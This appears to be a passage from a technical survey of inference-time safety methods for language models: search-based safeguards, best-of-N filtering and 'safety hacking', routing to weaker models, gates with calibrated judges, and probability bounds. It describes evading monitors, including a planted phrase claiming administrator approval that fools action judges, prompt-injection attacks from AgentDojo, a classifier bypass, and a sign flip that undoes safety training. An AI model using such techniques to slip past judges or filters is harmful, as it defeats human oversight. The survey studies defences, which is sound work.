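Ji and colleagues' practical system, InferenceGuard, searches for a good answer in blocks of 32 tokens. In the main tests it generated 128 candidate continuations at a time and continued from the best quarter. Candidates that exhaust the budget receive a large penalty. If every candidate fails, the system tries once more, avoiding the tokens that the failed candidates used at each position. A critic network with about 0.7 billion weights predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within the budget and how helpful it will be.

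The system was tested on Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained for safety. The table gives the share of answers within the budget and the average time per answer.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget (%) | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: within budget (%) | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 29.47 | 1.1 | 75.89 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, same budget | 60.07 | 58 | 97.76 | 58 |
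| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.14 | 65 | 99.7 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04 | 71 | 100 | 39 |

These are large improvements, but answers take 30 to 65 times as long. About one in eleven of Alpaca's answers still went over a budget that the theorem's ideal policy would never exceed. The practical system differs from that ideal policy in several ways.

One limitation is that InferenceGuard considers only continuations it samples from the frozen model, while the ideal policy can choose any token. When Ji and colleagues sampled 500 complete answers per prompt from Alpaca and returned the best one, only 65.74% of the returned answers were within the same budget. This implies that for about a third of the prompts, none of the 500 answers was within budget. InferenceGuard does better because it can abandon a bad opening early. But if both of its attempts at a block fail, it continues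 with candidates that are over budget.

The critic is also only approximate. It was trained on five answers per training prompt, all written by the frozen model unaided, so it predicts how the frozen model would finish an answer, not how the ideal policy would. It accepts an unfinished answer if it predicts a greater than 50% chance of ending within the budget.

The software also has to use a finite penalty in place of the theorem's infinite one, though this difference probably matters least. If the system could compare every possible answer, any penalty larger than the task cost of the best safe answer would rule out the unsafe ones.

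The most serious gap is the learned cost function, and we can't tell from the table how large that gap is. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to calculate the safety rates. The 100% for Beaver therefore means that every answer selected using the cost model also scored as safe under that model. People might have judged some of those answers harmful. Nonsense can also score as safe. A baseline that chose tokens using the cost model kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the budget, but the published examples are barely grammatical.

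InferenceGuard's highest harm scores were just under the limit. The theory predicts this, because a system that maximizes helpfulness gains nothing by staying further below it. But if the model that scores harm slightly underestimates the harm in one of these answers, the answer's true harm is over the limit.

A perfect test result doesn't establish a probability of one, even by the cost model's standard. The test set has 3,400 prompts, and zero failures in 3,400 random trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.09%, at 95% confidence.

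A simple program could close every gap except the learned cost function. It would run the cost model on each finished answer and replace any that was over budget with a fixed refusal that the cost model accepts. This would guarantee that every answer is within budget, whatever the user wrote. With Alpaca, it would refuse about 9% of the test prompts. But an attacker could still look for harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

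### Limiting the average instead

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), published by Chittepu and colleagues in July 2026, keeps only the average harm score within a set limit. It subtracts λ times the harm score from the reward, so λ sets how much reward is lost per unit of harm.

To set λ, the developer samples several answers from the frozen model for each calibration prompt. For any value of λ, the software can reweight these answers according to the tilted distribution and calculate their average harm. Raising λ never increases this average, so the software can test the middle of a range of values, then keep the upper half if the average is too high and the lower half if it is too low. Repeating this quickly narrows the range to the right value.

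A small example shows why a limit on the average is weaker than a limit on each answer. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to give a detailed answer, with reward 2 and harm 1, or a guarded one, with reward 1 and harm 0. If the score's weight in the tilted distribution is 1, the detailed answer has probability 0.73 when harm is ignored. To bring the average harm down to 0.1, LARA would set λ to about 3.2. The system would then meet the average limit exactly, but one answer in ten would still be harmful. A limit of 0.1 on each answer would rule out the detailed answer.

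Ji and colleagues' results show the same difference. One of their baselines for Beaver used beam search, which also keeps the best of several partial answers, and subtracted a fixed multiple of the harm cost. Its average harm cost was −4.21, lower than InferenceGuard's −2.94, but only 87.35% of its answers were within the budget, compared with 100% for InferenceGuard. According to Ji and colleagues, such penalties make the search too cautious with answers that are already safe. That lowers the average without fixing the answers over budget.

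Chittepu and colleagues tested different budgets on Llama-3.2-3B, returning the best of 20 answers each time. Lower numbers mean less harm.

| Budget for average harm | Price of harm (λ) | Measured average harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No price is high enough | – |

Best-of-20 only approximates the tilted distribution that the theory describes, but the measured average harm stayed within every achievable budget. Meeting the budget gets rapidly harder as it approaches the lowest average harm that the frozen model's answers allow. Reweighting can't meet a budget below that level.

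The improvement may not show up in other judges' ratings. Chittepu and colleagues had two sets of judges rate answers to 1,024 test prompts. Separate, specialized reward and cost models rated best-of-N as very harmful with λ = 0 and much less harmful with the calibrated value of λ. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with λ, although it did rate three token-level methods as less harmful at higher values. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. This explanation is plausible, but the specialized models come from the same line of research as LARA's cost model and may measure harm in the same way, so the results don't establish whether best-of-N's answers became safer by a broader standard.

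### When unsafe answers pass the filter

Many systems use a simpler design that generates N answers, discards any that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If the filter rejects every answer, the system returns nothing. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens when the filter makes mistakes. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer has passed the filter but is unsafe.

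Safety hacking has two parts, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination and amplification. Contamination occurs when the filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. Amplification occurs when the reward model scores these answers above the safe ones, so the system returns them more often than it would by choosing at random among the accepted answers. Safety hacking depends on the filter's mistakes, whereas ordinary reward hacking can happen without a filter.

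Suppose that 1% of the frozen model's answers to a request are unsafe, pass the filter and get a higher score from the reward model than any safe answer. The system returns an unsafe answer whenever its N samples include at least one of these, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N, or about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. If the filter accepted nearly everything, choosing at random among the accepted answers instead of using the reward model would return one of them only about 1% of the time.

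The unsafe answers don't have to outscore every safe one. Pick any score as a threshold. Let s be the probability that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above the threshold, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The system is certain to return an unsafe answer if at least one unsafe sample is above the threshold and no safe sample is. This gives a lower bound:

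probability of returning an unsafe answer ≥ (1 − s)^N − (1 − s − u)^N

With s = 0.0001 and u = 0.01, the bound is about 0.94 at N = 500.

Whether the problem keeps getting worse depends on how often safe and unsafe answers get very high scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe answer approaches one as N grows if a threshold can be chosen for each N so that N × s goes to zero while N × u grows without limit. A large sample will then almost certainly contain an unsafe answer above the threshold and no safe one.

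Even a filter with high average accuracy can fail when a system samples many answers. If the filter wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000, and the reward model scores those answers slightly higher than the rest, a system that samples 3,000 answers will return a wrongly accepted one 95% of the time.

Wachi and colleagues illustrated the condition with a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were typically five times as large for the accepted unsafe answers as for the safe ones. As the number of sampled answers increased from 1 to 8,192, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When the errors were the same size for both groups, that share fell to zero by 32 samples.

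### Safety hacking in language models

To test this with real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful requests from three standard collections and generated 256 answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 and ranked the accepted ones with a reward model from the Beaver project. The true safety of each answer was unknown, so they used labels from a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, as a substitute.

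They then repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. The table gives the percentage of returned answers that the HarmBench classifier judged unsafe. For N = 256, it separates cases in which no safe answer passed the filter from those in which an unsafe answer outscored all the safe ones.

| Filter and reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
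|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With 256 samples, a safe answer was nearly always available, so most of the remaining failures came from the ranking. Replacing Beaver with Skywork changed only the ranking, and unsafe answers decreased instead of increasing. One likely reason is that the Beaver project trains its reward model to score helpfulness separately from harm, so a detailed reply to a harmful request can still count as helpful.

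The increase with Beaver is much smaller than in the simulation, and with ShieldGemma it is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. But these percentages count only cases where the system returned an answer. With ShieldGemma, the system returned nothing 14.2% of the time at N = 1 and only 1.3% at N = 256. The share of all requests that received an unsafe answer therefore probably rose by more than the percentages in the table. A developer who samples more answers to refuse less often also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake.

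As N grew, the returned answers got higher scores from Beaver but lower ratings from GPT-5-mini, which Wachi and colleagues had prompted to penalize both unsafe and useless answers.

The unsafe rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes, so strictly speaking they measure how often two safety models disagree. The test requests were also all harmful, so the rates would be lower for ordinary traffic.

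InferenceGuard could have the same problem, since it also looks for the most helpful answer that a learned model of harm accepts. Wachi and colleagues proved their results only for systems that sample complete answers independently. They suggest that methods that repeatedly steer an answer towards high scores might amplify a filter's mistakes even more, but they haven't tested this.

### Limiting amplification

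Wachi and colleagues show that a system can limit amplification by staying close to the filtered distribution, which is the frozen model's distribution restricted to accepted answers. Let κ be the share of this distribution that is unsafe. Let C be the coverage coefficient from the analysis of best-of-N, now measuring how far the final policy moves from the filtered distribution. Then

probability of returning an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

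N doesn't appear in this formula, so if C stays bounded, sampling more answers can't push the risk towards certainty. The risk doesn't fall to zero either, because the filter accepts some unsafe answers and a system that stays close to the filtered distribution will still return them. At C = 1 the system picks at random from the accepted answers, and the probability of an unsafe one is exactly κ, which only a better filter can reduce.

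The method, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the pessimistic reweighting described earlier to the accepted answers. It also restricts scores to a fixed range, so a single extreme score can't dominate. C is then at most 1 plus the width of this range divided by β, the setting that controls caution.

In the simulation, κ was 0.025, the range was 4 and β was 1, so C could be at most 5 and the formula's upper bound on the risk was 34%. The measured rate was much lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N. With β = 0.02, which makes the method much less cautious, the rate reached 15% at N = 8,192.

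When the reward model ranks safe answers well, the pessimistic method can do worse than simply picking the highest-scoring answer. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for picking the highest score. The pessimistic method stays close to the filtered distribution, so it could not make full use of Skywork's ranking. It protects against a bad reward model, but a developer with good evidence that the reward model ranks safe answers well may do better without it.

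### Proofs about harm and proofs about a model of harm

Ji and colleagues' theorem is about the harm score of each answer, while Chittepu and colleagues' theory is about the average harm score. Both define harm by a learned model's scores. Better search or calibration would bring a real system closer to the proved results, but wouldn't make the learned model more accurate.

Wachi and colleagues' bounds are about true safety. The price is that they contain quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as κ. They prove that

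κ ≤ E ÷ (T² × q)

where E is the filter's average squared error on the frozen model's answers, T is the safety score an answer needs to pass, and q is the share of answers that pass. If E is 0.01, T is 0.95 and q is 0.83, at most about 1.3% of accepted answers are unsafe. To estimate E, a developer needs reliable safety labels, which usually means asking people. Like the guarantees for best-of-N, the bound depends on the error for each particular prompt, which an attacker can exploit.

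A developer with access to reliable labels can also test the whole system directly. If people check the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find none unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests would get an unsafe answer. This bound applies to harm as people judge it, and it holds even if the cost model, critic and search work badly. But like other statistical guarantees, it doesn't cover requests chosen by an attacker.

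## Can a system gain safety by choosing between policies or blocking actions?

A system can also leave a model's output as it is and decide whether to use it. It can let another policy make some of the choices, pass a request to a different model, go back to an earlier version, or stop an action before it takes effect. Stopping actions matters most for agents, which use tools to send emails, move money or edit files, because revising the text of an email doesn't undo it once it has been sent.

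### Mixing an agent with a classifier

Policy mixing averages the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried it on text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels actions for harms such as killing, deception and stealing. They picked ten games, trained one agent per game to score as many points as possible, and froze the agents. They then used other games to train a separate classifier for each kind of harm. At each choice, the system acts with

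new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The classifier's probabilities come from a softmax that favours the actions that look least harmful, and α is the classifier's weight.

Suppose the agent would attack a guard with probability 0.9, and the classifier gives that action 0.1. Averaging the two with α = 0.5 gives an attack probability of 0.5. Even a classifier that gave the attack zero probability could lower it only to 0.45. The tilted distribution multiplies the probabilities instead, so it could bring the probability of an attack close to zero.

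The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and harm scores scaled so that a player who chooses at random scores 100. Each steered agent avoids one kind of harm. The "all violations" column averages over these agents, and the last two columns show the agents steered away from killing and from deception.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
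| Trained agent alone (α = 0) | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 104 | 92 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Correct labels instead of a classifier | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At α = 1 the trained agent has no influence, and the system scores no more points than a random player. Much of the reduction in harm therefore comes from the system no longer playing to win. Better classifiers wouldn't recover the points, since a system given the correct labels scored only 13.1.

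The agent with an artificial conscience was trained with a penalty for actions that a model predicted to be harmful. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms this kind of training. At α = 1, their mixture does commit fewer violations in total, and far fewer that involve killing. But at α = 0.2, where the two approaches have the same number of violations, the agent with the conscience scores 27.7 points and the mixture 19.2. For a developer who can retrain and cares about harm in general, training looks like the better choice.

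Points probably fall so quickly because mixing interrupts long plans. Averaging the policies' probabilities is equivalent to tossing a biased coin before every move to decide which policy picks it. At α = 0.2, the agent picks ten moves in a row only 11% of the time.

A system could instead toss the coin once per game. To average 19.2 points that way, it would have to use the classifier in about 59% of games, and its violations would average about 122, compared with 106 for mixing at every move. But if each of two policies causes an accident in at most 1% of games, choosing one at the start guarantees a rate of at most 1%, while switching between them during a game does not. For example, if one driver always passes an obstacle on the left and another always passes it on the right, a car that alternates between the two drivers can hit it.

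The classifiers were 88.8% accurate on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because killing is so rare in the games that a classifier that never reported it would be right about 99% of the time. The published scores imply that only about one in nine actions flagged as killing really involves killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accepted these false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Results also varied widely between the ten games, and the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

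Changing a sign in the formula makes the system favour harmful actions. When Mujtaba and colleagues did this to the agents with an artificial conscience, the killing score at α = 0.8 rose from 102 to 163 and the deception score from 98 to 162, both higher than for the agents that never had a conscience. They present this as useful when the original training aimed at the wrong values. It also means that anyone who can edit the mixing code can undo safety training without changing the weights.

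### Sending sensitive conversations to a safer model

Routing has one model write the whole reply. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Later that month, The Decoder reported that the system was switching models for single messages on "sensitive or emotional topics", and that users could find out about a switch only by asking.

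OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

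Most of this improvement comes from retraining GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't report the router's effect separately, but it depends on how many relevant messages the router catches. In conversations about suicide, the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. If the router caught 80% of such messages from people using GPT-4o, and the ones it missed were no harder than the rest, undesired answers would fall by about 42%.

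Messages that show signs of suicidal thinking are difficult to catch because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that they make up 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million. A router that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would switch models for 450 messages that needed it and about 10,000 that didn't. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. False alarms are less of a problem for a router than for a filter that refuses, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model.

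### Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model

For cybersecurity and biology, developers route risky requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that screen GPT-5.3-Codex use for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gives no measured rate. Security professionals can regain access by verifying their identity. For some flagged requests to GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs additional safety checks and lets the user retry with a faster, less capable model.

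Using a router to send dangerous requests to a weaker model gives an assurance that a refusal doesn't, because no wording can extract a skill that the weaker model lacks. The protection depends on the router catching those requests, since any it misses go to the stronger model.

It is hard to measure how many harmful requests a router misses, because resistance to known jailbreak techniques is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Claude Fable 5, which falls back to an Opus model when a classifier flags a request, is an example. At launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests an outside partner sent it, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

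Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, but Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic says its classifiers have a "safety margin": they block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect classifier, though the judgement that the bypass was low-risk is largely Anthropic's own.

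Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In biology, the company at first blocked almost everything and later relaxed its restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't publish how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction comes from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

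Outside testers measured how much the safeguards affected performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, while the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. Through the API, flagged requests are refused unless the developer turns on the fallback. With the same weights and classifiers, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with the fallback on, and 55.56% with it off and refusals counted as failures.

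In Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards sometimes switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the system passed 17.6% of the tasks that were diverted to Opus 4.8. Testing the safety of each model separately doesn't cover tasks that one model starts and the other finishes.

### Returning to an earlier model

A rollback routes every request to an older model, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Its advantage is that the developer already has test results for the older system and experience running it, and these apply again if the developer restores the old prompt and filters along with the old weights. But a rollback also removes any safety improvements in the newer model, and it requires a suitable older version.

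A system can apply a rule selectively only if it can check the facts the rule depends on. When it can't, sometimes the only choice is to withdraw the model. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it temporarily suspended both models for everyone.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

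A gate checks each action an agent proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. Researchers call a gate around a trained policy a shield. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks for which rules a gate can prevent every violation without ever interfering with an agent that follows the rule. Without the condition about interference, the question would be trivial, because a gate could prevent every violation by blocking every action.

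Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule only if every violation of the rule shows in a finite history of actions. The gate must also be able to compute from that history and any supplied facts whether the next action would break the rule.

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

- It must never email private data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list.
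- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed total per day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

A gate can enforce the spending cap by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is $100 and the assistant has already sent someone $70, the gate allows another transfer of $30 but blocks one of $40. Revocation is simpler, because the gate only has to record whether it has happened. Both guarantees hold whatever an attacker writes, provided that every transfer and email goes through the gate and the clock can be trusted. Like a list of banned words, they cover only what the rule specifies, so the assistant could send $100 to each of fifty strangers without breaking the cap.

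By contrast, no gate can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The assistant might still confirm later, however long it has waited, so no finite history proves a violation. The gate can't retract a payment, and blocking it in advance would interfere with an assistant that was going to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. A gate could enforce a stricter rule, that the next action after a payment must be a confirmation, by blocking every other action, though it couldn't make the assistant confirm.

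Developers also need to check the rules themselves, for instance whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can always find the answer in a more limited language, where totals only rise and the gate compares each one with a fixed number. Spending caps, quotas and revocation can all be written in this language, so developers have a good reason to keep their rules simple.

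### Rules that need a judge

The rule about private data requires a judge, usually another language model, because no simple program can determine whether an email contains any. The judge scores how likely each proposed action is to break the rule, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more violations but also more harmless actions. For a given judge, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, and no way of processing the same information can improve on it.

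Blocking actions can make a system safer if the judge that evaluates them has more information. Ray took actions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and presented each one twice with identical wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. A judge that sees only the action can't tell the two versions apart. Given the context, a judge with 7 billion weights rated the unauthorized version as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion weights scored 56.1%, barely better than chance.

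Conformal calibration turns a judge's scores into a bound on missed violations. The developer collects n examples of real violations, has the judge score them, and chooses a threshold that satisfies

(violations missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The added 1 accounts for the next violation, which the developer hasn't seen. If future violations resemble the examples as closely as the examples resemble each other, the gate will on average miss no more than the target share of them. This holds however poor the judge is, because a poor judge leads to a lower threshold and more blocking. In the worst case, the gate meets the target by blocking everything, which makes the agent useless.

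That outcome is common with small samples. With 18 examples, the left side of the formula can't be lower than 1/19, or 5.3%, so even a perfect judge can't meet a 5% target without blocking everything. Ray split 35 violations in half for calibration and testing, and found that all 23 judges had to block everything at the 5% target. At a 10% target, a gate using the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

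Calibration requires far more examples when an agent takes many actions. To keep the risk below 5% over a task with 50 actions, the simplest method is to divide the 5% equally among them. This gives a target of 0.1% per action, which requires at least 999 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but the developer then needs a representative sample of tasks.

The bound also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. Ray added a 16-token phrase to the judges' input saying that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. A developer could allow for such attacks by calibrating to a stricter target, but would first need to establish how much damage the worst attack can do, and testing one phrase gives only a minimum for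 that damage.

### What the agent does after a block

Blocking an action doesn't end the task, and the agent may try something else. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. When a gate blocks an action, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Records made without a gate would look the same for both systems, so testing a judge on a fixed list of actions can't show how safe the whole system will be.

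To measure this effect, Ray ran a small agent on tasks containing attacks, 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Gate with 7B judge | Gate with 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked (%) | 0 | 12 | 78 |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 25.4 | 24.3 | 18.0 |

With the smaller judge, the gate blocked 78% of calls, so most of the apparent improvement in safety may come from how often it blocked rather than how well the judge recognized attacks. If every attack needed just one call, blocking 78% of calls at random would have reduced the 45 attacks to about ten. The reduction with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

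Some attacks succeeded only when there was a gate. In a paired test of 389 tasks, the gate with the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 attacks that had failed without it now succeeded. With the smaller judge, the gate prevented 34 attacks and 5 newly succeeded. Ray takes this as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Random variation between runs might account for some of the new successes, but developers still have to test the agent with the gate in place and count the attacks that newly succeed as well as those the gate prevents.

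A gate that keeps a record of earlier events can respond better to retries. In a two-step model of an agent that may try again after a block, Ray calculated the lowest intervention cost that keeps the risk at 5%. The cost was 0.55 for a gate with a full record of the episode and 1.14 for one with fixed thresholds.

People can also learn from blocks. An attacker who can see when a classifier intervenes can keep changing a request until it gets through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest users also pay for false alarms.

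Intervening early can leave an agent with better options than blocking an action at the last moment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Once the robot is far away and time is running out, blocking an action may no longer prevent the violation. The paper's monitor describes each situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and uses records of past runs to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. It then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current situation, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

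In tests with simulated household agents, giving the agent a new prompt when the monitor predicted high risk reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks the agent completed without the monitor. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The monitor's predictions depend on recorded runs, and each intervention can lead the agent into situations that those runs cover poorly.

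## Which safety properties of the frozen model carry over to the deployed system?

Developers often test a frozen model and later add a prompt, a selection step or a filter. Some of the earlier results still hold for the deployed system, at least in a weaker form, but developers have to establish others again. For several methods, a short calculation shows how much of a result still holds.

### A limit on how much likelier a failure can become

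If no answer to a prompt is more than M times as likely under the deployed policy as under the frozen model, then a failure that the frozen model produces with probability p on that prompt has probability at most M × p in the deployed system. This holds because the probability of a failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as failures, and each of these is at most M times its value under the frozen model.

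Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) used this argument for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They compare a model with one trained without a particular work. The second model could normally reproduce the work only by accident, so if M is small, the first model is also very unlikely to reproduce it. The argument covers every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines failure.

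For best-of-N, M equals N. The system returns one of its N samples, so it can return a failure only if at least one sample is a failure, and the chance of that is at most N × p. If p is one in a million and N is 64, at most 64 answers in a million are failures, whatever the reward model prefers. The exact formula from Beirami and colleagues gives the same limit for each answer:

F^N − G^N = (F − G) × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2) × G + … + G^(N−1))

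F − G is the answer's probability under the frozen model, and the long bracket has N terms, none of them above 1, so best-of-N can multiply that probability by at most N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit differently, by bounding a family of divergences for best-of-N. One of these divergences depends only on the largest probability ratio, and its bound is log N.

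A filter that discards rejected answers and samples again gives M = 1/q, where q is the share of the frozen model's answers that it accepts. This is because each accepted answer's probability must be divided by q for the probabilities to add up to one, as in the filtered distribution that Wachi and colleagues use. If the filter accepts 80% of answers, M is 1.25. But q varies between prompts, and where the filter accepts one answer in 1,000, a failure that it wrongly accepts becomes 1,000 times as likely. A system that replaces rejected answers with a fixed refusal avoids this, because no answer except the refusal becomes more likely than under the frozen model.

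Token-level guidance can multiply an answer's probability at every step. With a weight of 0.1 and scores from 0 to 1, one step can make a token at most exp(0.1), or about 1.1, times as likely. Over 200 tokens, these factors can multiply to exp(20), or about 485 million, which is too large to give a useful bound. Factors can also multiply across an agent's actions. If an agent chooses the best of four actions at each of 20 steps, M for the whole task can reach 4^20, or about a trillion, whereas choosing the best of four complete simulated runs gives M = 4.

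The table assumes that rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Limit on M | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a fixed refusal | 1, except for the refusal | 1 |
| Filter that samples again | 1/q | 1.25 at q = 0.8 |
| Best-of-N | N | 64 at N = 64 |
| Pessimistic reweighting | 1 + 1/β | 21 at β = 0.05 |
| Tilted distribution over whole answers | exp(w) | 485 million at w = 20 |
| Token-level guidance over T tokens | exp(w × T) | 485 million at w = 0.1, T = 200 |
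| New prompt or steering vector | No general limit | – |

Pessimistic reweighting with β = 0.05 and the tilted distribution with w = 20 both weight their penalty for leaving the frozen model by 0.05. The limits differ so much because only the tilted distribution's multiplier rises exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, sampling from the pessimistic policy takes much less computation.

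### Small errors over long answers

The factors in token-level guidance would largely cancel instead of accumulating if the score for each partial answer were exactly the average of exp(w × final reward) over the frozen model's continuations. M for the whole answer would then be at most exp(w), but learned scores are not exact.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how small scoring errors add up. A model picks each token from *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the system should avoid *c*. The system's scores are correct except that they overrate every text ending in *a* by a small factor. If the error is 10%, the system picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, and the total variation distance from the correct distribution grows with length, from about 0.19 for 100 tokens to 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

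The VGB method sometimes erases tokens and continues from an earlier point. It sets the chances of adding and erasing so that, over many steps, the finished answers follow the target distribution even if the scores along the way are somewhat wrong. For a broad class of scoring errors, the result provably doesn't get worse as answers get longer. VGB could therefore restore a useful limit on M if w is small and the system runs long enough.

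### Why an average limit isn't enough

Developers more often limit the KL divergence, which can stay small even when some answers become much more likely, as with best-of-N. A policy that makes a one-in-a-million failure 10,000 times as likely and scales down all other answers evenly has a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. Vyas and colleagues prove that a KL limit does bound failures if the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probabilities is rarely far from its average, but developers would have to check that condition for each system.

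Freezing the weights sets no general limit on how a model can behave under a new prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single fixed transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The same weights can therefore produce entirely different policies under different prompts. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) studies a similar ability in untrained transformers with random weights.

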